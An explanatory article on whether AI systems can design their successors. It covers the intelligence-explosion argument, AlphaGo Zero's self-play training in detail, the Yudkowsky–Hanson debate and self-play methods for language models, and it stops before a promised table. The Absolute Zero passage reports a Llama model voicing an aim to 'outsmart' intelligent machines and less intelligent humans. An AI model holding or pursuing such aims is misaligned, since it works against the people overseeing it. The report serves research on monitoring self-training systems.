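# Can AI Systems Design Their Successors? Automated AI Design, Self-Play and the Path to General Intelligence

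## What it means for one AI system to build the next

An artificial intelligence system can get better in two ways. It can improve its numerical parameters while keeping the same design, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did when it mastered Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It can also write a program with a different design that takes over its work. Researchers have discussed this second possibility since the 1950s. If a machine can design a better machine, the new machine might design a better one still, and the chain might lead to general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

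### The parts that can change

A small neural network that plays tic-tac-toe might have nine inputs, one for each square of the board. An input is 1 if the square holds the network's own mark, −1 if it holds the opponent's, and 0 if it is empty. The inputs feed a middle layer of sixteen units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Further weights connect the sixteen units to nine outputs, which are the scores for each square. Counting weights and constants, the network has 313 adjustable numbers. Several other parts of the system can also change.

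| Part | What it is | In the tic-tac-toe player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (parameters) | The numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts | The 313 numbers |
| Architecture | The fixed plan of the network: which operations it applies and how information flows between them | Nine inputs, sixteen middle units, nine outputs, with every unit joined to all units of the next layer |
| Learning rule | The procedure that turns experience into changes of the weights | After each game, a small change that raises the scores of the winner's moves and lowers the loser's |
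| Objective | The quantity that training pushes up | The share of games that the network does not lose |
| Training data | The experience on which the learning rule works | Records of games, from people or from self-play |
| Scaffold | The ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps | Code that reads the board, rules out occupied squares and picks the highest remaining score |
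| Hardware | The chips and memory on which all of this runs | A laptop |

A million games of self-play change the network's weights and also its training data, since the network generates the games itself. Everything else stays as the programmer set it. The network may become very hard to beat on a nine-square board, but it cannot take in a sixteen-square board, whatever the values of its 313 weights. That board has more squares than the network has inputs.

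Suppose a coding program rewrites the file to add a second layer of sixteen units behind the first. The new network has 585 adjustable numbers. In the simplest case they start out random, so the network plays badly and must be trained before anyone can tell whether the second layer helped. The old network could not have made this change, because it only outputs nine scores. Successor design means that one AI system produces the architecture, learning rule, training data or code of another that replaces it. The coding program has designed an AI, but to design its own successor it would have to produce a better coding program. Recursive self-improvement is repeated successor design in which each system is better than the last at making the next.

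In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) notes that the word "self" fits this process poorly, because a system that changes most of its source code from one generation to the next has really built a different system that is better at reaching the same goals. He also distinguishes this process from lesser kinds of change. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. A program that tunes its own settings improves, but its basic method stays the same. Buying more memory doesn't count either, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, though engineering a faster kind of memory would count.

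### From the weights outward

For most of the history of machine learning, training changed only a model's weights. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes how researchers chose the form of the model, first linear models and later neural networks, and let a training procedure find the best weights. Models grew enormously in the 2010s and improved greatly, but people still mostly determined their architecture, data, objective, update rule and code. Models now write training exercises for themselves and grade answers, including their own, so they also help determine the objective. Both practices are standard at the leading laboratories. Work on systems that revise their own architecture or code is newer, and Weston and Foerster describe it as still in its infancy.

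One classification sorts methods by which of five things they change: weights, data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Self-play also changes the data, and a model that rewards itself changes the objective as well. Automated search over architectures and algorithms changes the architecture and the code, though under this classification it uses data that people supply. Only recursive self-improvement changes all five, and the only examples available were theoretical, chiefly the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The last row of the classification's table covers talk of self-improvement in the media and industry, and has a question mark in every column.

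Researchers use the word loosely too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, though their search favored recent work. They complain that researchers use the same "self-" terms for a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake as for an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

### The intelligence explosion, the seed AI and the bootstrap fallacy

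In 1950, Alan Turing thought it impractical to write an adult mind by hand. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his pace might do it in fifty years. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts that he proposed instead to program a child's mind and then educate it, hoping that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. In present terms, the mechanism is the architecture and the learning rule, and the writing on the sheets is the weights. Turing's proposal covers only half of the idea of one AI system building the next, because his machine would learn its weights but would not design a better architecture or learning rule.

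The other half came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Good (1962) added that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better design, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

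People still quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles machines would devise for the later ones.

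Good's argument is about skill at design. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates it with AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The example is misleading because self-play made AlphaGo Zero better at playing Go but gave it no ability to design Go programs.

The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than every human, and each system builds another that exceeds it by at least the margin by which AI₁ exceeded its own maker. Enough such steps lead to a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Most of the premises are true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent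 systems. He also warned that the conclusion depends on how intelligence is measured. An explosion on one measure can disappear on a logarithmic version of it, so the measure has to stay close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called the starting point of such a chain a seed AI, meaning an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He distinguished it from weakly self-improving processes, in which the results accumulate but whatever produces them stays the same. His example is human culture, where knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that gain it have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also improve whatever does the improving. By this test the tic-tac-toe network's self-play is weakly self-improving,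 since the same rule updates the weights after every game. Yudkowsky wrote that even recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, against simple measures supplied by the programmers, who would still do nearly all of the real work.

Other people in the field thought that no machine could improve itself without limit. They called the belief that one could the bootstrap fallacy, and Hall went through the case for and against the charge. The sceptics had experience on their side. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research, already listed self-improvement as a topic, but half a century of attempts had stalled at a disappointing level. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which used rules of thumb to look for new concepts (Eurisko could also revise the rules), came closest before they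 stalled too. Animals also learn only up to a limit, and chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI. Another argument came from inductive bias, the set of assumptions that a learner brings to its data. Fast learning takes strong assumptions, which narrow what a system can learn, so the sceptics concluded that any learner fast enough to be useful has limited scope.

Hall disagreed with the sceptics. By their reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, since it also searches and builds on what it finds. He found the example of the scientific community most compelling. One researcher can get stuck with bad assumptions, but when many researchers try different ones, someone eventually finds a set that fits. This is a good reply to the point about inductive bias but a weaker one to the charge as a whole, because science is a weakly self-improving process in Yudkowsky's sense,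 in which knowledge grows while the scientists' brains stay the same. Hall's conclusion is also demanding, since it requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists before unlimited feedback can start. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That guess has held up poorly, which matters because designing a successor requires programming.

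### How high to set the bar for general intelligence

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC puzzles for testing AI, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Under this measure, skill at a task counts for little by itself, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. AI companies tend to measure intelligence by the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and similar definitions require professional-level performance across occupations. The two standards give different results even for tic-tac-toe. A network that never loses after training on a million games performs the task as well as possible, but it learned far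 less efficiently than a child who reaches the same level in an afternoon.

The choice of bar affects what a chain of AI-built systems would have to achieve. The chain might reach the occupational bar with no new architecture if each system wrote exercises and tests for one more line of work and the next system trained on all the material so far. Accumulating material would not be enough for Chollet's bar, which requires some successor to learn more from less data. That suggests changing the learning rule or the architecture, although weights can also come to encode better ways of learning.

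Because AI research is an occupation, a system that works at a professional level in every occupation can already build AI. A chain of successors that leads to general intelligence must therefore start below that bar. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could begin to improve on its programmers' work before it matched people in every field. With a built-in sense for code, comparable to human sight, it might even surpass them at programming first. But he expected true recursive self-improvement to wait until the AI had significant general intelligence. Chalmers left open the possibility that it could start earlier. He restated the argument with two narrower capacities in place of intelligence: one that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. The first can grow explosively only if better programmers build still better programmers,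 and the second follows only if the two rise together. Whether they do is an empirical question for each pair. Chalmers found a link to doing science more plausible than a link to being happy.

### Three questions in one

Discussions of self-improvement often combine three questions: whether an AI system can design a better one, whether it can do so without people, and whether each round makes the next one easier. A yes to one doesn't settle the others. Suppose a script spends a night trying a hundred sizes for the middle layer of the tic-tac-toe network, trains every candidate and keeps the one that loses the fewest games. The script has found a better network without anyone's help, but it is no better at searching than it was before, so the next round will be no easier.

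Yampolskiy thought in 2015 that the fundamental open problem was whether a system of any capability could intentionally invent a more capable one. Ten years later Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the stage the field had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", in words that Scientific American reprinted. A bit such as a faster routine or a cleaner dataset makes the next system better, but people may still have designed that system.

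People can be more or less involved when one AI system builds the next. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop: those in which a person reviews every change; those in which an automatic signal, such as a test, selects the changes and people audit the outcome; and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed belong to the second group. Yudkowsky's scale instead describes the AI's share of the work. At the bottom, the AI tidies code as an optimizing compiler does. Several stages up, it makes the same kinds of improvement as its programmers, who are still better at it. A system could do most of the work and still depend on people to set the goals and decide which changes count as progress.

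Each round of self-improvement may yield less than the one before. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Chalmers described the same problem for intelligence, where a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, even an endless chain of successors would end up only about 21% above its starting point.

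Weston and Foerster want each round of AI development to get easier while people stay involved, an approach they call co-improvement. Developers would train and test AI systems specifically for research alongside humans, from picking the problem to analyzing the errors, so that both partners get better at it. They expect this to be faster than full autonomy. Past leaps came from combining new data with new methods, such as the ImageNet picture collection with the AlexNet network, and people found those combinations slowly, with many dead ends. They also expect co-improvement to be safer, because people who take part in each step can steer the research, whereas an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal. Their position paper includes no experiment comparing the speed or safety of mixed teams and autonomous systems. Yampolskiy had also considered mixed teams, but he hesitated to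 call their progress self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stay unenhanced. Co-improvement could still lead to the autonomous loop, since Weston and Foerster expect that, if it succeeds, it will produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself.

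## How AlphaGo Zero improved by changing only its weights

AlphaGo Zero shows how far a system can improve while its design stays the same. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero instead started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published the method in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

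### One training cycle

The network takes in the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the color to play. It outputs a list of 362 probabilities, p, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a number, v, which forecasts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

AlphaGo Zero doesn't play straight from these outputs. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that builds up a tree of possible continuations. During training, each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the record of every move on the path. On the way down, in each position s, the program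 picks the move a with the highest value of this sum:

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Σ adds up these counts over all legal moves b. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that those tries led to. P(s, a) is the probability that the network initially gave the move, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favors moves with a high average value. The second favors moves with a high initial probability that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more. At the current position, the program also mixes random noise into P so that any move has a chance of being tried.

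Suppose that only three moves are legal, k is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network initially gave A twice the probability. If it reaches a position worth 0.10, B's average falls to 0.35 and its visit count rises to 6. If the averages stay the same after that, A will have about 20 visits after 100 simulations, B 79 and C still 1. The moves' shares of the visits, 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01, are the search probabilities, written π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random using these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that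 it plays the most visited move.

When the game is over, the program scores it by the rules and labels every position with the result, z. The label is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win, and −1 otherwise. This is crude, since a blunder in a won game gets the same label as a brilliant move, but over millions of games much of the noise averages out. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

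l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the result and the forecast. The second multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign of the sum. This term is small when the network gives high probability to the moves that the search visited most. In the third term, θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares and c is 0.0001. This term discourages large weights, which helps to stop the network from memorizing chance details of particular games.

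If the network's forecast for the example position was 0.10 and the player to move won, the first term is 0.81, the second is 1.08 and their total is 1.89. If the weights changed so that the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and forecast 0.20, the total would fall to 1.53. A real update is much smaller and averages over 2,048 positions.

After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. If the two were equally strong, the new network would win that many by luck only about one time in fifty. The best network then played the next 25,000 games against itself, and the positions used for training came from the latest 500,000 games.

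### Why the search can teach the network

The network evaluates a position in a single pass. The search uses the exact rules to generate hundreds of later positions and applies the same network to them. Later positions are often easier to evaluate. For example, the network may misvalue a position when a capture is three moves away but give the right value once the stones are off the board. The search carries that value back to the present, as it did for move B. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest B straight away, so the next search starts with better suggestions and values. The search only has to be somewhat better than the network's first guess, because the next cycle starts from the improved network.

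In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared this cycle with his proposal for training AI safely. In his terms, the search amplifies a weak player into a stronger one, and training distills the stronger player back into a fast network.

Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much search helped, with a 200-point lead meaning about 75% of games won. The finished network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The searches used in training were much shorter, so their advantage over the network alone was probably smaller.

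A later DeepMind system, MuZero, allowed a more direct test of whether search helps learning, because it also plays video games, which simpler methods can learn without search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained one version on Ms. Pacman with search and another with Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't use search. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero also improved faster with more simulations per move during training, although six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy.

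### Training and human redesign

In the first full run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It used one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 chips. For a second run, DeepMind doubled the number of blocks in the network and started again from random weights. After about 40 days and 29 million games, this version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

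DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network of the first run, but the self-play version was the stronger player within 24 hours. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero played many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later it preferred variations that people hadn't known. It learned to handle ladders only late in training, although human beginners meet these long chains of captures early.

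However, some of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from people at DeepMind, who had also redesigned the network. AlphaGo Lee used plain convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small filters across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero uses a residual network, in which each block adds its input to its output, so information can pass around the block unchanged. It also uses a single network to choose moves and forecast the winner, whereas AlphaGo Lee had a separate network for each.

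To measure the effect of these changes, Silver and colleagues built networks with all four combinations, trained each on the same two million self-play games from an earlier run, and had each play using AlphaGo Zero's search. Using residual networks added over 600 Elo points, and joining the two networks added around another 600. A player 1,200 points ahead should lose about one game in a thousand. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. It also runs faster, but Silver and colleagues considered it more important that a single internal representation has to serve both purposes.

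Some of the first 600 points may be due to size, because the residual networks had 20 blocks of two layers each and the plain ones had 12 layers. All four networks also learned from games that a strong residual network had played, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the old design would have become if it had generated its own games.

The ratings of the finished programs also suggest that humans contributed much of the improvement. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master had the same architecture, search algorithm and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. Even so, it had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. This split is rough, because the programs differ in several ways. But self-play could not have produced the redesign, because it changes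 only the weights.

### What stayed fixed, and why that was enough in Go

People supplied everything except the weights and the games. They gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished board. The input had the shape of the board, and training used eight versions of every position, because rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. People also wrote the search formula and the loss, set the schedule for the size of the updates, and took the network's residual design from image recognition.

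A standard optimization program did set one part of the design, the constants of the search, but people had decided which settings it could change. The program first tuned them using a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, DeepMind repeated the tuning with the network from the three-day run. One trained network thus helped to set up the training of a stronger one, but only by playing the test games.

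A program with a fixed design can still improve a great deal at Go because of the nature of the game. It can simulate any line of play exactly, so a search 20 moves deep still has the correct board position. The rules determine the winner, so the label z is always right about who won, even if it is a poor guide to any single move. Games are also quick to generate, at about 19 per second in the three-day run. And because both players are copies of the same network, the opponent is always at the right level. A beginner who plays only champions learns almost nothing from the results, because they are all losses.

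### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

DeepMind's next two systems needed less game-specific knowledge. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero no longer needed the game's rules inside its search.

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules inside the search | Exact | Exact | A learned model instead |
| Results it can handle | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Also points scored during play |
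| Network that plays the training games | The best so far | The latest | The latest |
| Architecture | Chosen by people | Chosen by people | Chosen by people |
| Search method and loss | Written by people | Written by people | Written by people |

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes AlphaZero, which used nearly the same settings for all three games. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test for new networks. It also dropped the rotations and reflections, because pawns move in only one direction. It won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, even though AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetries to get eight times as much training data. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of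 its games against Elmo, also a champion program.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture could play chess, shogi and Go. Chess suits a convolutional network less well than Go does, because a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn has different options on different ranks. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so no single set of weights played all three.

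MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a board position. In training, the program takes a sequence from a game it has played, runs the second part five steps ahead and compares the predictions with what the search and the game produced. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions made from it are accurate.

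Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for the average score over 57 Atari video games. MuZero searched without using the rules, but it still needed a working game to learn from. The game supplied the legal moves in the current position, the new position after each move and the final result.

The experiments also show how much a perfect simulator helps. In Go, MuZero searched as well with its learned model as with the real rules, even when the searches were about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In the Atari games, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The paper suggests that the model was less accurate there. If so, the model's accuracy limits how much the network can learn from search.

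### Is self-play already recursive self-improvement?

AlphaGo Zero is closer to recursive self-improvement than the tic-tac-toe player, which only raised the scores of the winner's moves. AlphaGo Zero's network is part of the search that generates its training data, so as the network improves, the data improves too. This partly meets Yudkowsky's condition for strong self-improvement, which is that gains also improve the process that produces them.

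But the search formula, the loss and the architecture stay the same throughout training. This kind of learning can run out. If the network already gives each move the same probability as the search does, the second term of the loss provides no further correction. The network's forecasts may still improve, but it can't learn anything more from the search about which move to play. A larger network or a different search might restart progress, but either would have to come from outside the loop. In DeepMind's project, people doubled the size of the network for the second run.

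AlphaGo Zero also didn't gain any skill at designing Go programs. Each network helped make the next only by generating better games for it to learn from.

The process can also work without self-play. MuZero used the same cycle of search and training in Atari games, where it had no opponent.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older dispute about how quickly AI could overtake people. Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for an intelligence explosion so fast that a single system outgrows the rest of the world. In October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence for his side.

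As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought that architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialized components, which many companies would develop and trade. Yudkowsky had argued that a better architecture made an enormous difference between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson had replied that this looked like a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate culture. AlphaGo Zero then used none of the Go knowledge that people had accumulated over centuries, yet it was simpler than its predecessors and played better. A single laboratory had built it. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from posing no real threat to professionals to playing far better than them, without any program redesigning itself. To Yudkowsky, this meant that AI could improve very quickly even without recursive self-improvement. He admitted that the speed had surprised him too and that he had lost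 money betting against it.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy, and that success in one game was little evidence of that. Computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He argued that most real problems still need complicated combinations of such tools, and that in a large system the many details matter more than the basic architecture. He thought the best evidence would come from systems that are already broad, such as the human brain, and he agreed that neither view was easy to refute.

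Hanson's argument is stronger on breadth. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, and the rules of Go supply a perfect simulator and a definite result, which are hard to get in most other work. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply, and suggested that opponents might next argue that the wider world contains facts too hard for an AI to learn quickly. His case is stronger on whether architecture matters, since two changes to the network added about 1,200 Elo points. But this result also partly fits Hanson's view, because DeepMind borrowed the residual design from another field.

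The better test is whether AI systems become more general without becoming more complicated, and by 2021 Yudkowsky thought they had. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of an online chat that September, someone asked him how likely a sudden takeoff was now that systems like GPT existed. He said he had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems" and by how fast they improved with more compute. He could now imagine a system reaching human level or beyond without recursive self-improvement, and he found it more plausible that AI would stay below superintelligence for a while before any sudden takeoff.

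This departs from his earlier emphasis on self-redesign. If a simple architecture becomes general when developers train it with enough compute, reaching general intelligence may not require a new architecture at every step, or perhaps at all. Although AlphaGo Zero didn't use what people had written about Go, GPT models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so Hanson's point about accumulated knowledge still partly holds.

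## How far self-play and weight training can go outside games

A program that learns Go by self-play has an opponent of its own strength and a result that nobody can dispute. Most other tasks provide neither, so researchers have tried to supply both for language models. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems, another copy, the solver, tries to solve them, and a checker decides which answers earn a reward. The checker may be an interpreter that runs code, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules), a vote among the solver's answers, or another model. As in AlphaGo Zero, training changes the weights and the data, but not the architecture or the learning rule, which people set.

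Under a common learning rule, the solver writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For example, if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

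### Python as the referee

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the programming language Python as the checker and let a single model play both roles. Every problem consists of a short program, an input, and the output the program produces from it. For example, a program that removes the last letter of a word and reverses the rest turns "stone" into "nots". The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces "nots", or write the program from a short description and some example inputs and outputs. When the solver has to find an input, there can be many right answers ("stony" works too), so Python runs the program on the solver's input and checks that it produces "nots".

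In each round, the proposer reads a few earlier problems and must write a different one. The first example is a program that returns its input. Python runs each proposal and discards it if it crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on two runs. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so no person has to write it. The solver then tries the problem several times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts gives the proposer 0.75. The solver gets 1 for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. Training then updates the weights that both roles share, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and kind of problem.

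The main experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The one specialized for code improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained in a comparable way on human-written problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the training problems were about code. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training problems, the smallest model leveled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

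Two comparisons make this result look less like AlphaGo Zero's. The general-purpose 7B model started at 39.8 and reached 46.8 when the team trained it as both proposer and solver. When they trained only the solver, it still reached 45.4, so training the proposer accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model, which went through ordinary further training after its first training on text, scores 46.7, so self-play took the base model about as far as Alibaba's usual methods had. Doing this without human-written exercises is a real achievement, but "zero data" describes only the self-play stage, because the base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

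Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model given the same training sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. They conclude that people still need to watch a system that writes its own exercises.

### Votes, card games and a judge that learns

Python can only mark problems that someone has put in the form of a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote, so that the model could write ordinary mathematics questions. They start with two copies of one model. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. The proposer, which they call the Challenger, earns

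1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of attempts that agree with the vote. Five out of ten earns the full 1 and nine out of ten only 0.2, and a penalty discourages near-copies of other questions. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its answers agreed with the vote.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, improved from an average score of 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics tests over three rounds. The first round accounted for 5.5 of those 6.5 points, according to the scores on the *R-Zero* project page.

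In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to games, where the result is clear, and tested whether skills learned there carry over to other tasks. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. It writes out its reasoning before every move and gets a reward only when the game ends. Because the first player may have an advantage, the program keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

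With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on eight reasoning tests, none of which involved games, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7. The changing opponent also mattered. When trained against a fixed one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model went from never winning to winning 62.5% of its games, but its reasoning scores improved less, probably because it had found weaknesses particular to that opponent. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits such as working through a problem case by case, which late in training appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over much less, appearing in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions.

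However, poker alone had brought the model to 43.4. A three-card game can't contain much mathematics, so the training probably drew out reasoning that the model had learned from text. The results for other models fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained 2.0 points, and a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason gained 1.4.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a successor that kept improving for longer, adds a third player, a Judge that can score any answer, including an essay or advice with no single right version. The Judge starts as a ready-made model for rating answers. A fixed Judge can teach the solver only the distinctions it already makes, so *J-Zero* also trains the Judge, using pairs in which one answer is expected to be better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because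 only the solver has practiced answering. In the other, the Challenger splits a problem into parts, the solver answers each part, and the Challenger assembles the results into an answer that counts as better than the solver's direct attempt. This is the same idea as in Christiano's account of AlphaGo Zero, with a list of easier questions in place of the tree search.

The Judge learns by reducing the loss −log σ(J⁺ − J⁻), where J⁺ and J⁻ are its scores for the supposedly better and worse answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the supposedly better answer scores one point higher, σ gives 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

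Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with definite answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. It was still improving in the tenth and final round of training. In the same team's runs, R-Zero and another recent method, G-Zero, peaked in the second round. With a frozen Judge, the scores rose about as fast for about three rounds, then leveled off, ending at 52.7 and 16.4.

The training pairs were less reliable than the method assumes. Chu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge, and it rated the assembled answer better in only 21% of first-round comparisons. If its judgments were right, most of those labels were reversed. They became mostly correct from the fourth round, while labels for the other kind of pair became less accurate, falling from 88% to about 66%. The open-ended scores are also somewhat doubtful, because language models grade those tests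 and may reward a particular style. Scores rose from 6.2 to 28.6 on AlpacaEval, but only from 2.5 to 4.8 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard.

The four systems used different sets of tests, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

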